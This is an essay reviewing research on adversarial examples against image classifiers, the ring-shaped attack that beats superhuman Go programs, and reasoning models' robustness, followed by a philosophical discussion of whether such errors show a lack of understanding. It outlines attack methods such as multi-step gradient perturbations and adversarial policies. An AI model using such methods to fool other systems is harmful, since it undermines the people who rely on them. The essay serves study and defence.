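The main result connecting attacks with ordinary errors comes from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), in which Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue that a classifier's mistakes on computed perturbations and on random noise have the same source.

Take a picture that the classifier labels correctly and add random noise to every colour value. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and μ the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, the distance from the picture to the nearest error is

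d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, which is −2.33 for a share of 1%. If the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong when σ is 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. In a small photograph with 3,072 colour values, the same noise typically moves the picture by 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. A computed change more than 20 times smaller than the noise can therefore fool the classifier every time, even though it gets only 1% of the noisy copies wrong.

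Ford and colleagues measured several real networks and found that, for most pictures, the distance to the nearest error was close to what the formula predicts. In one example, they added noise with a σ of 0.08 to a picture of a panda, and an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack, with no chosen label, found an error at only 0.024, which the classifier labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. The formula could not have predicted this closer error because it had used only the poodle errors.

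The team concluded that adversarial examples should not surprise anyone who knows how classifiers perform in noise. The critics needed to reason the other way, from an adversarial example to ordinary errors, and the strength of that inference depends on how noisy the pictures are. Suppose the nearest error is 0.23 away. By the same formula, noise with a σ of 0.2 causes an error about 12% of the time, and noise with a σ of 0.1 about 1% of the time. With a σ of 0.02, or about five steps out of 255, it practically never does. An attacker who can move the picture by a little more than 0.23 succeeds every time. An adversarial example is therefore some evidence that a classifier will make errors in heavy noise, but hardly any evidence that it will misclassify a clear photograph.

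The link is also weaker for other kinds of damage. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made a network better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, it scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. Conversely, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already defeated still made classifiers' answers noticeably steadier under small everyday disturbances. Results under attack are therefore a poor substitute for testing a classifier directly on these other kinds of damage.

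### Fog, odd angles and an elephant

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a benchmark to measure how classifiers fail when nobody attacks them. They damaged ImageNet's test photographs in 15 ways, including blur, snow, fog, noise and file compression, each at five strengths. Newer classifiers had improved much more on undamaged photographs than on damaged ones. On the undamaged photographs, ResNet-50 made 55% as many mistakes as AlexNet, the oldest network they tested (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%). On the damaged ones, it made 76.7% as many.

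Ford and colleagues report that Inception-v3, which gets about 77% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, averaged 38.8% accuracy on the published set of damaged pictures. That average doesn't predict accuracy for any real camera, because it gives frosted glass the same weight as a change in brightness, and the strongest damage the same weight as the mildest.

The team also noticed that the benchmark's creators had saved the damaged pictures as compressed JPEG files. Under the strongest noise, a version of Inception-v3 trained on noisy pictures classified 57% of the pictures correctly when the team added the noise directly, but only 10% when it used the compressed files. In one example, the label changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine", although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. This is the closest case to the panda example that happened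 without an attacker, but the compression came on top of heavy noise that anyone could see.

The school bus that Marcus and Davis printed came from a study of objects in unusual positions, in which Inception-v3 was right in only about 3% of randomly chosen poses. To check whether other models made the same mistakes, Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with at least 90% confidence and showed them to two other ImageNet classifiers. For the median object, AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 99.4%. The detector YOLOv3, which had learned from a different collection of photographs, got 75.5% wrong. These rates apply to poses chosen because they had already caused a confident mistake, not to random poses. Still, the mistakes carried over between models much better than computed stickers carried over to real cars. One of the team's explanations is that photographers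 mostly show objects in their usual positions, so networks trained on such photographs share the same gaps. If so, changing to another model of the same kind would not help much.

Alcorn and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. They say only that this view "might be" unlike the training data. A fatal accident would matter far more to the critics' argument than any test score, but this was a failure of the whole car, and Alcorn and colleagues did not test its camera system.

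The elephant in Mitchell's essay comes from *The Elephant in the Room* (2018). Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room, and ran a leading detector as they moved the elephant around. The detector missed the elephant in some places and labelled it a chair in one. Its results for other objects changed too. It missed a cup and some books, and its label for a chair changed to couch.

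To measure how common this was, the team moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. In 20.6% of positions, the detector's results for the original objects changed substantially. This fell to 4.5% when the pasted object did not cover any of the original ones. Much of the effect therefore came from covering objects, which would make them harder for people to identify too. The 4.5% of cases without any covering are stranger, because the objects whose labels changed or disappeared were still fully visible. The team suggests possible reasons, including that a detector uses information from outside the box it draws around an object and that the cut edges of a pasted object look unnatural.

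Rosenfeld and colleagues tried the elephant in many positions, as Alcorn's team did with its random poses, rather than computing anything to fool the detector. But real camera images don't contain pasted-in elephants, so the study shows that detectors can be unstable without showing how often users would notice.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers wrote more than 2,300 papers on attacking and defending machine learning in the roughly six years to February 2021, according to Hyrum Anderson's *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021). *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, reports a search of the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, which found no real incident that came from adversarial examples.

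They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fake websites. In July 2022 the detector had been uncertain about some 9,000 pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found decades-old tricks. These were real attacks on a machine-learning system, but the attackers had apparently not needed to compute anything. Even so, in its slides the team answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

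Real products also put other obstacles in an attacker's way. Ivan Evtimov, who had worked on the stop-sign stickers, observes with Cui and colleagues in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that the vast majority of this research studies a neural network on its own. Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several layers that each mix machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them.

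Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In the most costly, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. They impersonated real people rather than adding a perturbation to a picture. In another case, outsiders found that malware could pass an antivirus program if it contained text from the program's list of trusted files. This fits Goodfellow's broad definition of an adversarial example, but Raff and colleagues class it as a weakness reported by a third party, not a confirmed crime.

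They also calculated when a robust model is worth having. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks that always succeed, a model immune to those attacks has to be more than 94.05% accurate to do better overall. This assumes every mistake is equally harmful. A bank that loses far more money to a successful attack than to an ordinary mistake should accept a larger loss of ordinary accuracy.

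*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, still reports no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It cites Apruzzese's team for this, so it adds no independent search. Practitioners do not dismiss the threat. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, found that all six of the most studied attack types could apply to real systems, but that research is "often too generous with the attacker" in the access to information it assumes.

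A lack of recorded incidents is weaker evidence than it seems. A successful faint perturbation leaves a normal-looking picture with a wrong label, which the victim could easily take for an ordinary mistake, and companies have little reason to publicise their weaknesses. The records do support the conclusion that people who attack these systems usually have easier methods.

### Which pictures bear on trust

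The panda, the ostrich, the turtle, the toaster patch and the computed stop-sign stickers support the security claim that someone with enough access can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Even this claim needs qualifying for the panda, since no known attacker has to hide a change so completely. None of these examples shows how often a system will fail in ordinary use. The fooling images best fit the case of the phone thief, who can show the machine anything. A user is unlikely to come across one by accident.

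The case against overtrust rests on other examples. The parking sign described as a refrigerator, the toothbrush mistaken for a baseball bat and the overturned school bus were all errors on unaltered photographs. Each is a single example, but the corruption benchmark and the study of poses show that such failures were common among the classifiers of 2018 and 2019 when pictures differed from their training data. The elephant and the tape on the 35 mph sign also belong here, with some reservations. McAfee's technicians applied the tape on purpose, but dirt or wear could plausibly change a digit in a similar way.

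Mitchell's essay began with mistakes that involved no attacker, and Marcus's paper included several, so their warnings about relying on machines do not depend on the adversarial examples. Those warnings also concern how people behave, because a classifier that fails in fog is dangerous only if someone relies on it in fog. None of these experiments measured how much people rely on classifiers in such conditions.

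## Are more capable systems harder to fool?

The classifiers behind the critics' examples are now about a decade old, and AI systems have become far more capable since. If networks are easy to fool because they do not understand their inputs, and competence brings understanding, newer systems should be harder to fool. Mitchell doubted that bigger networks and more data would supply common sense, so she would reject the second premise. If newer systems are no harder to fool, that would be evidence against the view that the problem would fade as systems improved, but not against Mitchell's view.

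The prediction holds only in part, and the results differ by kind of system. Image classifiers become robust when engineers train them for it, but they usually lose some accuracy on ordinary images. Go programs far stronger than any human player still lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Reasoning models often become harder to fool when they reason for longer, but the evidence is thinner and there are important exceptions.

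### Adversarial training today

High accuracy on ordinary images does not by itself protect a classifier from attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes a network that classifies 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but 0% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the usual limit for this dataset.

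The main defence is still adversarial training, which the panda paper introduced, but in a much heavier form. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its goal roughly as follows:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with no colour value moving by more than 8/255

In this formula, f is the network, θ its weights, and L the loss for the correct label y. The attacker solves the "max" inside the brackets by finding the most damaging perturbation δ for each picture, and the trainer solves the "minimise" outside by choosing weights that keep the loss low even on the perturbed pictures.

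The panda paper's method looked for δ in a single step, while the current version usually takes ten. It starts from a small random change. At each step, it computes the gradient, moves every colour value by 2/255 in the direction given by the gradient's sign, and limits each value's total change from the original to 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

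Engineers also need far more pictures than CIFAR-10 contains, and they now get them from image-generating programs. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that a network trained only on the real photographs got 77.2% of ordinary test pictures right and 56.9% under a 40-step attack. When nine out of ten training pictures were generated, the figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Bigger networks and longer training also improved both scores, so accuracy and robustness rise together when the training aims at robustness.

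Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers show the same pattern. Reznik and colleagues compared four of them with people. The smallest, with 44.5 million weights, classified 71.0% of ordinary pictures correctly and 42.2% under attack. The most robust, with 196.5 million weights, scored 79.7% and 62.3%. The training recipes also differed, so size may not explain the whole gain.

### The scores since 2018

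Researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. It uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and a network gets credit for a picture only if all four fail. The network that leads the CIFAR-10 ranking scores 75.28% there, but *MeanSparse* (2024), which describes the method behind it, gives 78.21% under a single 50-step attack. Even the AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack, because a stronger attack might fool it on more pictures.

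The 98 networks in the main CIFAR-10 ranking date from 2018 to 2024 and have an average accuracy of 53.4% under attack. The record reached 70.69% and then 71.07% in 2023. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71%, and MeanSparse, a step applied after training, brought it to 75.28%. Wu and colleagues' best network scored 74.97% under attack but got 95.76% of ordinary pictures right, about two points more than the leader.

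In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all the robust models in the ranking with ordinary classifiers, because papers on robustness seldom show how much accuracy the protection sacrifices. The table gives his figures for the most robust network on each dataset. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and the limit for ImageNet is 4/255. The last column, calculated from his figures, gives the share of inputs that must be attacks before the robust network makes fewer mistakes, assuming the ordinary one fails against every attack.

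| Collection | Robust network, ordinary pictures | Robust network, under attack | Best ordinary classifier, ordinary pictures | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 32% |
| ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 16% |

Some of the difference in ordinary accuracy comes from comparing networks of different designs. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet network with an ordinary one of the same design, the average loss in accuracy fell from 17.9 points to 8.5. One reason for the loss, according to the MIT work on non-robust features, is that a robust network has to do without those features.

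The loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures has shrunk over time. The robust ImageNet networks of 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy on them, and those of 2024 averaged 77.4%. But when Bunzel wrote in July 2026, the newest model in the ranking was from 2024, which may mean that progress slowed or only that fewer people were submitting models.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reported 76.63% on CIFAR-10 from a network that used a different learning method and no adversarial training. This would be the highest score so far, and a surprising one, because it would mean that a network can become robust through the way it learns, without practice against attacks. But the network's answers are partly random, so the test used a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random runs, and the score is not directly comparable with the ranking. The team also ran the test itself.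 The result is weak evidence of a new record until other people have tried to break the defence.

### How well do people do on the same pictures?

A score of 75% is hard to judge without knowing what a person would score. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team labelled the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong after AutoAttack altered them. If people would get the other 7,371 right, the average person would score 90.46% on the full set, compared with the network's 73.71%. That implies that the three got about 64% of the difficult pictures right.

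People labelled the same pictures more accurately before the attack, so the perturbations had misled them too. For example, they no longer called one altered picture of a horse a horse. The team judged that 727 of the altered pictures no longer fitted their original labels. Some of these showed nothing clear, but 39% looked like a different object, and the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer for them.

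Bartoldson and colleagues argue that, because people misread these pictures too, the benchmark makes networks look further from human performance than they are, and they present their results as a more optimistic view of progress. But removing the 727 pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap is still about 17 points.

The comparison is also uneven because AutoAttack computed the perturbations to fool the network, not the people. The three people belonged to the research team, and the 90% estimate assumes they would make no mistakes on the 7,371 pictures they did not see. The figure is therefore a rough estimate of how well people do on pictures altered to fool a network, and it does not measure how robust people are.

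To predict what more computing would achieve, the same team trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful chips of 2024. This is a long extrapolation from networks of one design, and the team says that better algorithms could change it. Still, it suggests that scaling up today's method will not be enough to match human performance in practice.

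### Superhuman at Go, and beatable

Go is a cleaner test of the prediction. The best programs are far stronger than any person, and a player can only place a stone or pass. Every game has an opponent trying to win, so a program that plays well should have learned to deal with attacks. Go also does not force a program to give up ordinary strength to become robust.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it uses a neural network to search ahead in an adjustable number of steps, called visits. About 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

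Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. Because someone could dismiss this as a technicality, the team barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained another adversary.

The new adversary found a real weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group because KataGo fails to defend it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of games.

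The adversary loses to amateurs at Go but beats a program that beats professionals. Its method is simple enough for human experts to copy without a computer's help, and they have used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) says it is also easy to tell a novice how to defend against the method. The ring fits the critics' description of a machine error better than the panda does, because it is in plain view and a weak human player can see what is wrong.

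KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues tested the result, along with two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network judges whether a group of stones is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. They then trained a new attacker against each defended program. The table gives the attackers' results when the programs used 65,536 visits per move.

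| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

All three attackers in the table used some version of the ring. To a person, the versions look nearly alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned about one did not carry over to the next. The transformer's result makes it unlikely that the convolutional design was the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn about positions it would not create.

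The defences partly worked. KataGo with the added positions never lost to the original adversary, and the new attackers won much less often than the first, which had won 97% of its games. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, and think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. So far, though, an attacker who can practise against the finished program has always found a way to beat it.

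Wang and colleagues concluded that "capabilities are not enough" and that robustness will need its own effort. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong went further, with a title that begins "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs". The developer made his suggestion about local rules in a comment under that post. Whether the title is right depends on what "superhuman" means, since KataGo beats the best people at ordinary Go but loses to people who know about the ring. The Go results are the clearest evidence that a system can have high average-case reliability and very little worst-case robustness.

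### Models trained on pictures and text

The classifiers in the rankings learned only from labelled photographs. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned from a far larger collection of pictures paired with text, and it can label a picture by choosing the description that fits best. If broader training solved the problem, CLIP should be harder to fool.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* attributes adversarial examples to the breadth of networks' categories and measures that breadth for CLIP. Its measure, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of pictures varies. Real photographs of one kind of scene, such as bedrooms, vary in about 20 directions. The pictures that CLIP matches strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" vary in more than 135,000, out of a possible 150,528, and the figure is about the same for pictures it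 matches strongly to a string of random letters. Because the category is so broad, an attacker can move any photograph into it with a small change.

Each of those pictures started as random noise, which a program changed until CLIP matched it to the words, so the high count partly reflects where the search began. A comparison of 18 networks is a better test of the measure, and it found that those with more compact categories were more robust. Even the most robust network had categories far broader than ours.

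Bartoldson and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the 2,629 altered pictures that their own network had got wrong. It labelled 44% of them correctly, compared with about 64% for the three people. Nobody had computed those perturbations against GPT-4, so the result shows how a general model copes with an attack designed for another system, but not how it would cope with one designed for it.

### Does thinking longer help?

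Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and users can let them reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against a range of attacks. They gave the models no adversarial training for these tasks, only more computation for reasoning. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, but there were important exceptions. This is the best evidence for the prediction, because a general ability seems to have made the models more robust without training for robustness.

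Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But they point out that the earlier work assumed an attacker cannot see the model's reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. They add that hiding the reasoning does not always solve the problem, for instance when the model uses outside tools as it reasons.

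*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) comes closest to the panda example because its tests include white-box attacks on images. It reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training. It proposes that reasoning helps a model resist an attack only if the altered input still resembles the model's training data. When the team weakened the attacks, which kept the altered inputs closer to the training data, the less robust models also began to benefit from extra reasoning.

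KataGo's results look similar, if its search counts as a kind of thinking. At 4,096 visits per move, the original program still lost 97% of its games to the ring attack. After KataGo had nine rounds of adversarial training, one new attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The comparison is loose, since the attackers were different and a more heavily trained one still won 42% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But in both cases, extra computing at decision time helped much more once training had fixed part of the weakness.

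The three studies of reasoning used models from 2024 and 2025, and systems have improved a good deal since. The studies also tested different attacks on different models, and no benchmark like RobustBench puts their results on one scale. The finding that longer reasoning can help is fairly well supported, since separate teams saw it in both proprietary and open models. It is still unclear how much longer reasoning protects a current model against a perturbed photograph.

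## Does being fooled show that a machine does not understand?

Marcus and Mitchell based their claims about understanding mainly on other evidence, but some writers inferred a lack of understanding directly from the fooling images. *Thinking Required* (2015), an early critique of deep learning, treats these images as a sign that a network does not "really understand the concepts". It compares the network to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without knowing the language. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) prints the ostrich and the turtle just before a section titled "AI doesn't understand", though that section opens with Siri's response to a request for a litre of books. According to *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (2022), attacks like those on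 the panda and the stop sign show that these models "cannot understand by themselves".

The Chinese Room fits poorly with this evidence, because Searle's room gives flawless answers and he still denied that the person inside understood Chinese. On his view, a network that nobody could fool would understand no more than the one that labelled a panda a gibbon. The 2022 paper takes a similar position. It accepts that training can make models more resistant to attacks, but holds that a machine without conscious experience could not appreciate what a picture means. The adversarial pictures therefore matter only to critics who think the errors themselves are evidence that a machine does not understand.

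### The argument in steps

That critic's argument goes as follows:

1. The classifier makes an error that no person would make, such as labelling a panda a gibbon.
2. Anyone who grasps the concept of a panda would not make that error.
3. Therefore the classifier does not grasp the concept of a panda.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but a defender of the machine can attack either of them. The critic can avoid much of this trouble by using the attack to find out how the classifier works, instead of counting it as a mistake:

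1. A faint pattern flips the classifier's answer, although it leaves in place everything people use to recognise the panda.
2. If the classifier relied only on what people use, the pattern would not flip its answer.
3. Therefore the classifier relies partly on something else, and already did so when it labelled the ordinary photograph "panda".

This version of the argument is stronger because it also applies to the classifier's correct answers. In his 2018 lecture notes, Goodfellow illustrated the idea with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. He wrote that algorithms "often get the right answer for the wrong reason". The same suspicion appears in the "Potemkin village" passage of the panda paper.

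Showing that a machine relies partly on something other than what people use to recognise pandas does not show that it doesn't understand them. To conclude that, the critic has to add that a machine understands pandas only if it recognises them as people do. This is a claim about the word "understand", and no experiment on pandas can settle it.

### Would no person make the error?

The experiments with people support this premise only for very faint changes and for people who have time to look.

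Machines also have to be compared with real people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. When Marcus wrote that no healthy human being would ever mistake a turtle for a rifle, he presumably had in mind someone with good light and plenty of time. He was probably not thinking of someone whose opponent had coloured the turtle to exploit weaknesses in that person's brain.

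### Knowing something and showing it

The premise that anyone who grasps a concept would not make such an error is weak, because a system can know something and still fail a test of it. Psychologists know this problem from studying infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains it with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

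Babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it rests on a surface. This shows that they know things fall, and that they drop their toys because their hands are clumsy. A test that removes such an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Because a chimpanzee's vocal tract may not suit speech, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

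Firestone, who ran the label-guessing experiments with Zhou, argues that comparisons of people and machines almost always omit this distinction, and he cites Marcus's 2018 paper as an example. People and classifiers take the same test under different constraints. A classifier receives every number in an image file, while a person sees a screen through imperfect eyes. Some perturbations are too small to change what an ordinary display shows, so the person never sees the altered picture. Researchers had nonetheless inferred "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines" from changes that people could not see.

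In his clearest example, which does not involve an attack, Shimon Ullman and his colleagues cut photographs into small patches. People could recognise an aeroplane from a patch showing its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy dropped abruptly when the patch got slightly smaller. The accuracy of convolutional networks declined gradually on the same patches. Ullman's team concluded that people and networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When another team chose patches by testing the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped just as abruptly.

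Firestone accepts that people and networks needed different patches because they find different features useful. He considers this a fairly minor difference, like a child's preference for stickers over money, but the stronger version of the critics' argument depends on that difference. He also does not claim that machines understand anything. He separates the question of whether they process pictures as people do from the question of whether they are truly intelligent.

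### Is the panda like the baby's toy?

Firestone's distinction excuses the classifier's error only if the cause was something other than its grasp of pandas. Eyesight cannot be the whole explanation, because people with unlimited time to study visibly altered pictures still usually named the right object.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing competence. They count the cause of a failure as auxiliary only if it lies in parts of the system that do not produce its normal successes. They cite research on a network that learned modular addition, the kind people do on a clock face. The network had already formed a general method, but answers it had memorised kept interfering until further training removed them. Nakkiran's classifier of black-and-white pictures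 also fits this description, because it was robust until it began to memorise wrong labels.

The relabelling experiment at MIT showed that faint patterns of the kind attackers exploit also help a typical image classifier label ordinary photographs correctly, so its errors and its correct answers partly share a cause. By Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, then, labelling the panda a gibbon is not a mistake that hides a human-like way of recognising pandas.

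*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which examines arguments against attributing minds to language models, adds that a failure shows that a system lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is consistent with the system having it. An isolated failure seldom meets that condition. Adversarial examples are not isolated, since an attacker can produce one from almost any photograph. But an equally good explanation is that the classifier can tell pandas from gibbons in ordinary photographs, partly by means that humans don't use. This is close to the conclusion of the stronger version, and it leaves open whether the classifier understands.

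The distinction between performance and competence also helps the critics, because a machine can do a task well without the competence a person would need. In his blog post *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warns against assuming that a machine that succeeds at one sophisticated task can do others, as we would assume of a person. Millière and Rathkopf think that AI researchers use the distinction almost entirely in this way, and seldom ask whether a machine that performs poorly might still have the competence.

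### Artefacts

People who discuss the faint patterns tend to treat them either as noise or as real features of the objects. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner (2020) proposes that some of them are artefacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns that come from the interaction between an instrument and the world. (His summary of the famous attacks repeats Mitchell's mistake of giving "yield" as the stop sign's wrong label.)

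One of his analogies is the Doppler effect. The pitch of a train's horn drops as the train passes, and a naive listener may think the horn itself has changed. The drop is regular and carries information, so weather forecasters can use the same effect to measure how fast something is approaching. The listener is wrong only about where the pattern comes from. Lens flare in a photograph is another artefact, as are the checkerboard textures that early image-generating programs left in their pictures. Researchers traced the checkerboards to the settings of one operation and learned to reduce them.

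Buckner's most exact analogy is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series rebuilds a signal by adding up sine waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the series is

(4/π) · (sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …)

The sum overshoots near each jump, peaking at about 1.18 instead of 1 with five sine waves. With 125, the peak is still about 1.18 but closer to the jump. The overshoot is a reliable sign that a jump is near but gives the wrong value for the signal. It might be useful for measuring the rhythm of a heartbeat, but using it to set the voltage of a pacemaker could be a serious mistake.

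If the pattern added to the panda is an artefact, the classifier is like the naive listener. It responds to a regular and informative pattern, but one that comes partly from how it processes pictures and may carry little information about gibbons. So it is not quite right to say that the classifier sees nothing, or that it sees something we do not.

Buckner suggests that the faint patterns might be artefacts, but that they might also be like the real contrasts in plumage that birds with four types of colour receptor can see and most people cannot. To tell the difference, he suggests looking for the same pattern with many different methods, since an artefact of one method should not appear in the others. The MIT team's five network designs all learned from the same relabelled pictures, which is some evidence that the patterns are not an artefact of any single design. But all five were convolutional,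 so they could share an artefact.

### Are they like optical illusions?

Buckner counts perceptual illusions among the artefacts. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. Most people make this error every time, and it comes from a visual system that usually works well. Nobody concludes that they lack the concept of length. So someone can grasp a concept and still make bizarre, repeatable errors about it.

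People can overrule a visual illusion, but an image classifier can't overrule its response to an adversarial example, and this is the difference that matters most for understanding. Someone who has measured the two lines in an illusion will say they are equal even though they still look unequal, because their knowledge of length is separate from how the lines look. The classifier that mislabelled the panda outputs scores for a list of labels and has nothing separate that could overrule them. Reasoning models may have something closer to a second judgement, which would fit the finding that longer reasoning sometimes helps them resist attacks.

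Illusions also have a narrower range of effects than attacks, as Wichmann and Geirhos pointed out. Firestone mentions the photograph of a dress that some people saw as black and blue and others as white and gold to show that two similar brains can give very different answers, but both groups agreed that it was a dress.

Researchers have also tested networks on illusions that fool humans. Firestone reports that convolutional networks show some of these illusions and not others, and suggests that part of the difference may come from the task, since a network trained only to name objects has had no training in judging how long a line looks.

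### Three things "understand" can mean

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that disputes about whether AI systems understand often come more from different assumptions about what understanding requires than from disagreement about the facts. How strongly an adversarial example counts as evidence depends on which of at least three meanings of "understanding" a critic has in mind.

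In the least demanding sense, a classifier understands "panda" if it can usually tell pandas from other things. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) describes this ability using the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term "knowledge how". It argues that deep networks have this but generally lack knowledge with a rationale, because nobody can see their reasons. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar idea, "instrumental knowledge", as statistical connections that support useful predictions.

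Such knowledge comes in degrees. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones. An adversarial example shows a similar limit in a machine's skill. A bank clerk who accepts an expert forgery still knows how to recognise banknotes, and the forger succeeds by imitating the signs that the clerk relies on. The attack on the panda also imitates signs that the classifier relies on, although people do not use those signs. In this sense, a classifier that labels nearly all ordinary photographs correctly understands quite well, and Go programs that beat professionals but lose to the ring attack understand Go.

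People who say that a machine "doesn't really understand what a panda is" usually mean more by "understand" than sorting. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) looks for a modest standard for concepts that support inference, one that animals could meet. He takes it from research on a parrot named Alex, who could say whether two objects were the same or different in colour, shape or material, even when he had never seen them before. On this account, having the concept of one colour requires contrasting it with another colour and combining both with other properties, such as shapes.

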